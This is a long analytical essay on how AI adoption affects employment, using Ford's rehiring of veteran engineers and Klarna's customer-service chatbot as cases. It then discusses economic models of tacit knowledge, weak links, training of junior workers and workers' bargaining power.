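Ford had been losing experienced staff for reasons other than AI. In August 2022 it announced about 3,000 white-collar job cuts to save money and move from combustion engines to electric vehicles, according to *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs* (Krisher, 2022). *Ford Workers Opt For Retirement To Maximize Pension Payout* (Ford Authority, 2022) reports that around 1,000 salaried employees chose to retire that year because they could take their pension as a lump sum, which rising interest rates were about to make much smaller.

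The Detroit Bureau reports another round of cuts after that, mostly in engineering. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had complained that the company needed 25 per cent more engineers to do the same work. Bove (2023), in *Ford’s CEO is the new face of a more ‘efficient’ corporate America*, describes this as part of a wider drive for efficiency. Ford has cut a total of about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026).

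AI may still have contributed. If managers believed software could make up for lost experience, they had less reason to persuade experienced staff to stay or to record what those staff knew. Poon's admission suggests some managers believed this. But he was vague about why the engineers left, and the 2022 cuts would probably have gone ahead without AI.

### Whether the veterans improved Ford's cars

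Poon spoke just after Ford came first among mass-market brands in a survey of new-car buyers by the research company JD Power, and many articles connected the two. JD Power (2026) asked 78,514 people about problems in their first 90 days with a new vehicle and added repair data. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, ahead of Nissan with 156.

That was 41 fewer than the year before, so Ford's previous score must have been 193. The mass-market average also improved by 10, from 187 in J.D. Power's *Fewer Physical Vehicle Controls and More Problematic Touchscreen* (2025) to 177. Better cupholders contributed more than any other change to the industry-wide improvement. If Ford had improved only as much as the average, it would have scored 183 and remained worse than most of the market. About 31 points of its improvement therefore need an explanation specific to Ford.

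The veterans are one of many possible reasons for Ford's improvement. Since 2023, Ford has put engineering, manufacturing and purchasing under one manager and replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It also involves suppliers earlier, which it credits with a 30 per cent fall in problems at the launch of new models. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections), which Ford attributes to better software. A separate team of 40 people works on software quality with the help of more than 100,000 automated AI tests, while the veterans' design reviews are part of vehicle engineering.

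Ford finished only four points ahead of Nissan, so a five-point change could have decided who came first. The veterans may well have contributed that much, but the ranking can't show whether they did. Ford could find out more by comparing parts the veterans reviewed early with similar parts they did not.

The savings are also hard to attribute. Rosenholtz reports that Farley credited the veterans with "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" in lower costs, but in Rogelberg's longer quotation, Farley is talking about falling warranty and recall costs in general.

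Ford's other results are much less impressive. In 2025 it issued 153 recalls, breaking the single-year record of 77 that General Motors set in 2014 (The Auto Wire, *Ford Sets New Recall Record in 2025*, 2025). Over most of 2026 it issued fewer recalls, but they affected more vehicles (Kalmowitz, *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*, 2026). Ford also scored below average in J.D. Power's study of longer-term dependability (SlashGear, *JD Power Has Named Its Most Dependable Large Light-Duty Pickup For 2026*).

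| Measure | What it covers | Ford's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial quality, 2026 | Problems in the first 90 days | 152 per 100 vehicles (mass-market average 177) |
| Dependability, 2026 | Problems after longer ownership | 228 per 100 vehicles (industry average 204) |
| Recalls, 2025 | Faults in vehicles of any age | 153 recalls, 13.0 million vehicles |
| Recalls, 2026 to 24 September | Faults in vehicles of any age | 75 recalls, 14.0 million vehicles |

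*Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that Ford's two-year total had reached 249 recalls and 28.0 million vehicles by early December. If those two years are 2025 and 2026, Ford has issued 96 recalls this year.

These figures don't prove that the veterans failed. Many of the 2025 recalls involved models from 2021 to 2024, which Ford designed before most of the veterans arrived. *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* (Accardi, 2026) reports that about 40 of the 2025 recalls repeated earlier software fixes because Ford could not reliably confirm that the first attempt had worked. Without those, the total would still be 113. Ford also doubled its safety team and says it now looks harder for defects. In *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer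 group, said the number of recalls partly reflected pressure from the US safety regulator.

Galhotra says recalls are a trailing measure and expects them to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones. He may be right, but he could not say when they would fall. A 90-day survey can't show whether he is right, because many of the faults an experienced engineer would anticipate take years to appear. Better evidence will come when the vehicles the veterans helped design have been on the road for several years.

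### Klarna's chatbot

In February 2024, the buy-now-pay-later company Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the bot was handling two-thirds of customer chats. The average conversation took two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. Klarna expected the bot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

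Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* reports that the agents Klarna's chatbot replaced were contractors. It attributes the chatbot's success to clear instructions and good documentation, which a new employee would also need. If so, much of the necessary know-how was already written down.

The time saved may be smaller than it looks, because the chatbot probably got the easier questions. Suppose two-thirds of chats are easy and used to take a person five minutes each, while the rest took 23. The average would be 11 minutes, as Klarna reported. But if the chatbot handles the easy chats in two minutes each, it saves three minutes per chat rather than nine.

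The fall in repeat inquiries is more impressive, since Alibaba's assistant for support workers did not reduce them. However, repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up.

By December 2024, Klarna had stopped hiring and had used an AI-generated version of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, to present its financial results. He said the presentation was meant to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs, Fortune (2024) reported. Klarna had already shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, according to Finextra.

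In 2025 Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. He now thought it critical to assure customers that "there will always be a human if you want" (Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*). When headline writers called the chatbot a failure, he objected that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work, not less (OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*).

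Both moves make sense if customers contact Klarna for different reasons. Someone asking when a payment is due needs a quick answer. Someone charged for a parcel that never came may want a person who can make an exception, or may just want to be heard. In mid-2025, Siemiatkowski said that AI would handle the easy questions and people would provide a "VIP" service, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna has not published figures that separate customers whose problem was too hard for the chatbot from those who preferred a human. A better chatbot would reduce the number of problems that are too hard for it, but might not change how many customers prefer a human.

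Klarna looked for students, people in rural areas and devoted users of its service to work remotely and log in when needed. Devoted users already know the product, but a customer would be unlikely to reach the same worker twice. Klarna was restoring customers' access to a person without trying to give each customer a lasting relationship with one.

### The work that stayed automated

Klarna kept its chatbot after the reversal and gave it more work. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved the company $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). These are the company's own numbers. They measure how much work the chatbot handles, not customer satisfaction, which could still be lower than it would be with a person.

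Klarna has also continued to shrink. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 3,000 employees in February 2026 and that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs. About 20 per cent of the staff leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, about 1,230 would remain after four years, so it could reach 2,000 while filling roughly half of its vacancies. In October 2026, journalists were still citing Klarna as a company that had changed its mind about AI, although it had reversed only a small part of its plan.

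Ford also still uses its cameras. Like the chatbot, they handle a narrow task while people do the rest, and Ford can quickly check whether a part is missing. People also made the final decision when the AI interviewer was used in the Philippines. Its results are stronger evidence than either company's own figures because they come from a randomised experiment.

In October 2025, the research company Gartner surveyed 321 leaders of customer service departments. Only 20 per cent, or about 64, had reduced staff while introducing AI, so most had no such cuts to reverse. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports this survey and Gartner's prediction that half of the companies that cut such jobs will refill them under other names by 2027. The forecasting company Forrester predicted that employers would quietly reverse about half of all layoffs attributed to AI, often by hiring cheaper workers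 abroad. These forecasts do not show how many employers have already reversed cuts.

### What the rehiring figures count

The most widely reported figure comes from a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, a recruitment company. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that just under one in three American and Canadian managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI had rehired for it. TechSpot omits that restriction and gives the figure as about 29 per cent of the companies surveyed.

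The difference could be very large. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 managers had cut a role mainly because of AI. Then 29 per cent of them would be 116 people, or about 6 per cent of everyone surveyed, whereas 29 per cent of the whole sample would be 580.

Robert Half counted managers who later hired for "the same or a similar position". A manager who cut 50 jobs and refilled one would count the same as one who refilled all 50. The person hired might also not be the one who was cut, and might have lower pay or different duties. Managers decided for themselves whether AI had been the main reason for a cut.

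About 40 per cent of managers said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, meaning what long-serving staff know about how their organisation works. Managers also said they had underestimated the need for people to check quality (38 per cent) and were disappointed by the gain in productivity (35 per cent). Some gave more than one reason. Their answers fit what happened at Ford, but a manager who regrets a decision may not know exactly why it went wrong.

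Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits if employers believe they cut too many jobs. Its survey could still be accurate, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want the full questions and the number of people who answered each one. TechSpot also mentions data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, which show a rise in the rehiring of former employees. Those figures don't depend on managers' opinions, but people leave and return to companies for many reasons besides AI.

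Reversals could also be more common than anyone has counted. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, notes that companies don't always announce them, partly because shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, so it is hard to know how often they happen.

### Telling the reasons apart

Whom a company hires, and when the original staff left, can help show what went wrong.

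An employer that has lost know-how should look for experienced people, as Ford did, because a newcomer wouldn't have it. The know-how may simply have been overlooked. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management whom Bussewitz interviewed, says companies often fail to work out what people contribute before they automate a process. Forrester's Betsy Summers mentions work that appears in no job description, such as noticing a colleague's mood or calling a quick meeting. An employer could record some of this before people leave, which would make a later reversal less likely.

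If employers still need people because the technology is weak, they should need fewer as models improve. Klarna's experience partly fits, because its chatbot did more work by the end of 2025 than at the start. But if Klarna's customers want a human however good the chatbot becomes, it will still need some staff. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank in Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs and called the decision an "error", but that description alone doesn't establish whether the technology was at fault.

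Some employers cut jobs for other reasons and blame AI. Information Age reports on an analysis which found that nearly 4,500 Australian technology workers lost their jobs in the first three months of 2026, and that employers gave AI as a reason every time. It would be surprising if AI could already do the work of all of them. Bussewitz notes that some companies cut jobs to free up money to spend on AI, which they can do whether or not AI can do the work. If such a company later finds itself short of staff, that shows little about what AI can do. Headlines can add to the confusion, as when they described Ford engineers who had left because of costs and pensions as workers replaced by AI.

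Lost relationships are the reason with the least evidence. An employer harmed by losing them should want back the particular person its clients knew, or see those clients leave. Neither Ford nor Klarna reported either outcome. Some of Robert Half's managers said they still needed people with relationship management skills, but a new employee can have those skills without knowing a single client. The lack of examples may partly reflect which jobs companies automated first. Klarna's customers had no regular agent to lose, and Ford's engineers worked on parts rather than with clients.

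The account manager's firm would face a harder problem than Klarna did. If the firm replaced her with an AI agent and regretted it, it could hire another person within weeks, but her clients would have no reason to trust that person as they had trusted her.

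## What this means for how fast jobs are automated

Forecasters often give one date for when a job will be automated, but three things have to happen, and they can be years apart. AI has to become able to do the tasks, firms have to hand the tasks over, and firms have to employ fewer people as a result. For example, AI might be able to look after bearings clients by 2028, but the account manager's firm might not let it do so until 2031. If the firm is growing, it might still have as many account managers in 2035 as it has now.

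### What know-how and relationships delay

Tacit knowledge mostly delays when AI can do the tasks, because AI can't learn them until someone has collected records of the work or found another way to teach it. It can also delay firms in handing the tasks over to a capable model, because each firm has to supply its own local knowledge. For example, a model may be good at choosing bearings but not know that one client's plant shuts in late July.

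Relationships mostly delay the handover of work to AI agents. Even if an agent could deal with every call, the firm might keep it away from clients who would take offence or follow their account manager to a rival. The firm would never hand over clients who always insist on a person.

Once AI can do a job, how soon employment falls depends mainly on demand and on how quickly staff leave. A firm worried about its client relationships may also prefer to wait for retirements. Employment can even fall before AI is ready to take over the work. Ford lost experienced engineers before its AI had learned what they knew, and Klarna had to start recruiting for customer service again.

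Long gaps between a technical advance and the automation of jobs are common. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Yet the economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. He also notes that more than 20 years have passed since driverless cars competed in a 2005 race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quoted the historian Paul David, who called the switch to electric power in factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". The wait may be shorter for office work, because a firm can rent an AI agent without buying a vehicle or rebuilding a factory.

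### If AI does four-fifths of the work

Suppose the account manager's firm has 100 people in her job, and each looks after 50 clients in a 40-hour week, or 48 minutes per client. If AI takes over 80 per cent of the work, each client needs just under ten minutes of a person's time, so one person can look after 250 clients. The firm then needs only 20 account managers for its 5,000 clients, and the other 80 lose their jobs even though AI still can't do the whole job.

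Each account manager can take on at most five times as many clients. If checking the AI's work takes a tenth of the original hours, each client needs 30 per cent of the original time and the firm has to keep 30 people rather than 20. The remaining work may also be hard to spread out, because in a shortage an account manager's 250 clients will all want to talk to her on the same morning. And if the firm dismisses 80 account managers, 4,000 clients will have to deal with an account manager they don't know.

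If demand grows and the firm has twice as many clients, it needs 40 account managers rather than 20. With five times as many clients, all 100 keep their jobs. The growth in demand depends partly on price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If people's time is the only cost of a service, AI is free, and firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls to a fifth of what it was. With a constant elasticity of *ε*, demand then grows by a factor of 5^*ε*, and the number of jobs changes by a factor of 5^*ε*/5. For every 100 original jobs, there would be 45 at an elasticity of 0.5, 100 at an elasticity of 1, and 224 at an elasticity of 1.5.

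That may be true of financial advice, which clients buy for its own sake, but the account manager's clients are buying bearings. If her work makes up 5 per cent of the price of a bearing, cutting its cost by 80 per cent makes bearings only 4 per cent cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1, demand grows by about 4 per cent, and the firm needs 21 account managers instead of 100. Her colleagues' best hope is probably the small customers who now order from a website and have no account manager. If AI made it worthwhile to give 20,000 of them one, the firm would need all 100 people again, provided these customers wanted the service.

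The table shows how many account managers the firm needs as AI takes over more of the hours.

| Share of hours AI does | Clients per person | Staff if demand is unchanged | Staff if demand doubles | Staff if demand grows fivefold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 80% | 250 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Growing demand can hide automation's effect on jobs for a long time. If demand doubles while AI takes over half the hours of work, a firm's headcount doesn't change. But if AI then goes from doing half the hours to 95 per cent and demand stops growing, nine out of ten jobs disappear. That radiologists have done well so far is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if AI took over most of the rest of their work. Jones himself expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for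 Uber.

### Why the last few steps matter so much

The steps that AI can't do also limit how much the whole economy can produce. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such steps "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, and improving its other parts would not have saved it.

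Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantities. Let *s* be the share of GDP that now goes on those tasks. Let *σ* (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and output grows by a factor of

(1/(1−*s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so an *s* of 0.8 gives a factor of 5, the same as in the account manager's case. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add only about 2 per cent to output.

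Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP. With their preferred *σ* of 0.3, the formula gives an output gain of about 19 per cent, which is surprisingly little for unlimited productivity in a third of the economy. But the calculation leaves out whatever the displaced workers could produce by moving to other tasks, and it is very sensitive to *σ*. With a *σ* of 0.75, output would rise to 3.4 times its original level.

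Jones and Tonetti list "negotiating a delicate business deal", running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that seem likely to stay with people for at least several decades. The list is based on intuition rather than measurement. If such tasks made up 5 per cent of the total and nobody ever automated them, unlimited productivity in the other 95 per cent would raise output about 3.6 times, again with a *σ* of 0.3. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

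They also simulate the future, allowing AI to speed up research as well as production. If automation continues at its historical pace, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been on the old trend. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference to growth whether people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever or none. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, annual growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. In that case the last few tasks matter much sooner, because income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some of them stay with people. (An infinite income is obviously a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real.)

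These figures are provisional. Jones's slides from May 2026, about a month after the paper, raised projected growth in 2040 to 13 per cent. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts at least 30 per cent by then because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as data accumulate. Under its assumption about how much data help, firms eventually automate every task, even though all tasks are essential. The model does not give a date for this, and the result depends on data eventually helping with every kind of work, including work that now leaves few records.

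All this makes it hard to forecast employment or growth from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test AI. A benchmark score helps predict only the first of the three dates, and equal gains in the score don't have equal effects. If the share of an account manager's hours that AI automates rises from 50 to 60 per cent, she can serve 25 per cent more clients, but a rise from 80 to 90 per cent lets her serve twice as many. As Jones (2026) argues in the paper accompanying his slides, growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

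Benchmarks also leave out much of the work that is hardest to automate, because their designers need tasks with answers they can check. An AI agent might score 90 per cent on a test of choosing parts and drafting quotations, yet be able to do only 60 per cent of the account manager's hours. Someone who relied on the score would expect her to serve ten times as many clients, when she could serve only two and a half times as many. The opposite mistake is to assume that little will change because little has changed so far.

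Weak links protect some tasks from automation, but not the people who used to do the other tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, everyone has a job because displaced workers move to whatever AI can't do. But a former account manager can't easily become an electrician, and her old firm needs only 20 people to handle the delicate deals.

### Young workers first

A firm can go from 100 account managers to 20 without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of them leave each year and the firm hires no replacements, it takes a little over 15 years. At Klarna, where a fifth of the staff leave each year, it would take a little over seven. This also spares client relationships, because clients get a new contact only if their account manager was leaving anyway. The people who would have been hired lose out, and most of them are young.

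Something like this may already be happening in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of workers to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. The August 2026 revision, with data up to June, found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

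The 19 per cent compares young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations with their employment in the others. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment in this age group has fallen by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the others, which leaves a relative gap of 19 per cent (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The fall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or being dismissed, and base pay has so far changed little. The July 2026 edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, shows that employment had fallen among young software developers and customer service workers but risen among their older colleagues. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, employment grew fastest for the youngest.

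In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that tacit knowledge may be part of the explanation. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, such as textbook material and written procedures. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on know-how gained through practice. This pattern would make sense if AI replaces what graduates know more easily than what they learn in their first ten years at work.

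The pattern could also arise because firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave end up with fewer young workers, whatever the older ones know. But this doesn't easily explain why employment of experienced workers grew, so that growth is some evidence for the tacit knowledge explanation.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and account for higher interest rates and remote work, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. But the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and trends for young workers in exposed occupations already differed somewhat before AI was widely used. With the fullest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. The gap is also larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys.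 The monthly figures follow firms with five years of records, so they miss young people who found work at new companies. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present the results as an early warning and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

The findings of other studies conflict. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide cites research by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell by 9 per cent at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment held steady. He also cites a Danish study that found widespread use of chatbots but little effect on earnings, and a Brazilian study in which AI seemed to displace young office workers but help young production workers. Results can depend on how researchers measure exposure to AI. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes an earlier American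 study that used five measures. On three of them, exposed workers were no more likely to be unemployed than others, and on the other two the difference was only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

### Rating jobs by their tacit knowledge

Most exposure measures depend on what AI could do when somebody compiled them, so they go out of date. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to rate how easy tasks are to automate in principle. He had a language model score about 19,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations on four things:

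- how much tacit knowledge the task needs;
- how much digital data exists for AI to learn from;
- how widely people differ in their ability to do it, on the theory that evolution has made everyone good at skills such as walking, which are hard for machines;
- how much better suited the brain is to the task than a neural network is.

Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed overall, but also to need more tacit knowledge. This fits the idea that AI threatens junior staff in well-paid professions more than senior staff. But needing a lot of tacit knowledge doesn't guarantee a low exposure score. A manager's work, for example, may leave plenty of data and vary greatly in quality from one manager to the next, which can raise the score.

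Schaal's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index of what language models can speed up, and different reasoning models gave similar scores. This shows that the method is consistent, but not that it is accurate, because models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. A more basic problem is that the model had only a written description of each task, which leaves out tacit knowledge. "Respond to customer enquiries", for example, doesn't include the account manager's ability to hear when an engineer is about to order the wrong part. The index also has no timescale, so it can help to rank jobs but not to predict when they will be automated.

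### What happens when nobody trains the juniors

If firms stop hiring young people, they may run short of experienced workers later. In Ide's model, this shortage could happen even if every young person still finds work.

In the model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each expert needs several routine tasks done, which either novices or machines can do. A novice who works for an expert picks up the expert's tacit knowledge and becomes equally skilled. Novices have no savings, and they can't borrow against know-how because a bank couldn't repossess it, so they pay for their training by working for low wages.

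Imagine 100 experts and 100 novices. If each expert needs two novices, the best 50 experts train everyone and the rest have no one to work with. If machines then take over some routine tasks, so that each expert needs only 1.25 novices, the best 50 train about 62 people and the experts ranked 51st to 80th train the other 38 or so. Output rises at once, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are at work. But the next generation learns from weaker teachers on average, and so does the one after that.

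In Ide's illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices, and the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps by 68 per cent, but growth from one generation to the next drops from about 30 per cent to 10 per cent. By the third generation, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the machines.

Firms automate anyway because they don't get the full benefit of the training they provide. The most sought-after experts would like to charge novices for training, but a wage can't go below zero. The account manager's firm has a similar reason to let AI do the quoting and order-chasing that a junior would otherwise do while listening to her calls, since the junior might take what he learned to a competitor.

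The September 2025 version of the paper estimated that if AI automated 5 per cent of entry-level tasks, long-run growth in American output per person would fall by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If it automated 30 per cent, growth would fall by 0.35 points. In the second case, AI would first raise output by 7 per cent, but that gain would disappear within 20 years, and by 2100 output would be 14 per cent lower than it would be without AI.

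Ide called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation rather than a forecast. He starts from growth of 2 per cent a year and assumes that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. He also assumes that AI replaces only novices and does not speed up innovation. The most doubtful assumption is that 65 per cent of growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. That figure is based on research into how ideas spread through trade and between economies, not on juniors learning from their seniors. If the true share were half that, his formula would give a loss of about 0.08 points instead of 0.35.

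The latest version, from June 2026, has no such headline estimate. It focuses on who trains whom, and describes conditions under which automation would do no harm. If AI saves experts enough time, the best of them can take on more projects and therefore more novices, which speeds up the spread of know-how. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does not reduce their training. New kinds of work for juniors would raise growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on employment points towards displacement instead, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the affected juniors go.

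AI might also do some of the training, as the software company's AI tool did for its new support staff, but that tool had learned from the company's best workers. If the account manager retires without training anyone, her firm will have no junior to take over and no new examples of her work for an AI agent to learn from.

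## What this means for human bargaining power

The account managers who keep their jobs will have to negotiate pay with an employer that needs far fewer of them. Their pay will depend on their leverage, the power to get better terms because others need what they can give or withhold. Hayek noticed that local knowledge gives its holder some leverage. AI could remove that leverage by giving the employer the knowledge without the worker.

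### Who should own the ovens

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's point into a model. For example, a company might have a headquarters and two cafés, each with a local manager. Each café needs equipment, such as ovens, and someone's knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The ovens are worthless without that knowledge. Either the managers or headquarters could own the ovens, and the model shows which arrangement produces more in total.

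Ownership matters because no contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning her customers' tastes. She will try harder if she expects to keep more of the money this brings in, and that depends on what she could earn if talks with headquarters broke down. She could run the café alone if she owned the ovens, but otherwise she would have no fallback.

The model divides the money by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Headquarters and the two managers can join in six orders, and the managers can work together only through headquarters. In three of the orders, a given manager joins before headquarters, so she counts as working alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining two she joins last and completes the group.

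Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café's assets. Two other quantities matter:

- *α* (alpha) is the share of *v* that she could produce alone if she owned her ovens.
- *λ* (lambda) is the number by which coordination multiplies *v* when headquarters controls both cafés' assets. If *λ* is 1, coordination adds nothing.

She gets the same amount for completing the group whoever owns the ovens. The rest of her reward for extra effort is *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if she owns them and *λv*/6 if headquarters does.

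Now suppose that nobody can separate the knowledge from the person who has it. When only one manager is present, the other café's ovens are useless, so headquarters gains nothing from owning both sets and *λ* drops out. A manager's reward under central ownership is then only *v*/6, compared with *v*/6 + *αv*/2 if she owns her café's ovens. Headquarters has the same reason to make an effort under either arrangement, so it is efficient for each manager to own the ovens that her knowledge serves.

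If AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can hold it together with the ovens, and coordination counts again. Central ownership gives the managers more reason to make an effort if *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2. Multiplying by 6 gives

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If a manager working alone could produce a fifth as much (*α* = 0.2), central ownership is more efficient when coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent (a threshold of 1.6).

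This condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. Suppose *α* is 0.2 and *λ* is only 1.3. The managers and headquarters would each work harder if they owned the ovens, but headquarters' extra effort could be worth more than the managers'.

Headquarters also has to cope with the information it collects. If it can coordinate only *K* of *N* similar cafés, the threshold becomes

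*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If headquarters can coordinate five of ten cafés and *α* is 0.2, *λ* would have to exceed about 2.5 to favour central control. If AI lets headquarters coordinate all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. AI can therefore favour central control even where headquarters already had the knowledge but couldn't use all of it.

Companies began centralising long before today's AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there came to decide what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s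 and have over 40 per cent today. These trends fit the model, but they also have other causes, such as private equity firms buying up small businesses, so they are weak evidence about what AI will do.

The model also describes total output, not how people share it. A café chain could produce more under central control while its managers earned less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's bargaining power to shrink as control becomes more concentrated.

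For the account manager, the equivalent of running the café alone would be serving her clients independently. Her *α* depends on her know-how and on whether her clients would follow her. Among financial advisers who are free to take client assets with them, about 40 per cent of those assets follow. If her clients' loyalty raised her *α* from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. Recordings of her calls could teach an AI agent which part to recommend without making her clients less loyal. She might therefore keep a good deal of leverage even if her know-how is copied, provided she is free to leave and work for her clients.

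### What could keep control local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give three reasons why control might stay spread out. One is that people may still be better at some things, such as reading a face or a voice, or dealing with cases too rare to have left much data. Such a rare case might be a longtime client asking for an unusual substitute part during a shortage. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink as AI systems learn from fewer examples.

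Communication also takes time. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself. Such delays are a good reason to spread decisions among many machines, but they give people no bargaining power if every local decision-maker is an AI agent.

Law and people's preferences are the remaining reason workers might keep bargaining power. Licensing rules can require a human to make certain decisions, competition authorities can block mergers, and data-protection rules can stop firms from pooling what they know. People may also insist on a human judge or therapist. These protections don't depend on AI being bad at the job, so they could outlast the others, but voters and legislators would have to keep supporting them.

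AI could also have the opposite effect. If it makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, a local manager could use it to run her café alone, which would raise her *α*. At an *α* of 0.6, the threshold is 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but think coordination will still favour the centre where businesses depend heavily on one another.

### A plan to keep know-how with individuals

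Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine want to use AI in this way. Drago co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about mass automation. Its title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-dependent countries to neglect their people. StationLM's summary of an interview with Drago describes the fear that societies with powerful AI may stop investing in human development for a similar reason.

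The argument starts from the claim that firms and states look after ordinary people partly because they need them. An employer trains staff because it needs their work, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep people healthy and educated. If AI could do all the work, firms and states could lose these reasons. *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) calls tacit knowledge "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance", because so much of it is local, physical or tied to a particular situation and never reaches the internet.

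They think a central planner would struggle to collect it all, because it would have to watch and listen to people everywhere, even with "a spy in every cafe", and people would resist. That may be true of a government trying to plan a whole economy. But the account manager's employer needs to know only about bearings and its own clients, and it already has the emails, orders and possibly the telephone system.

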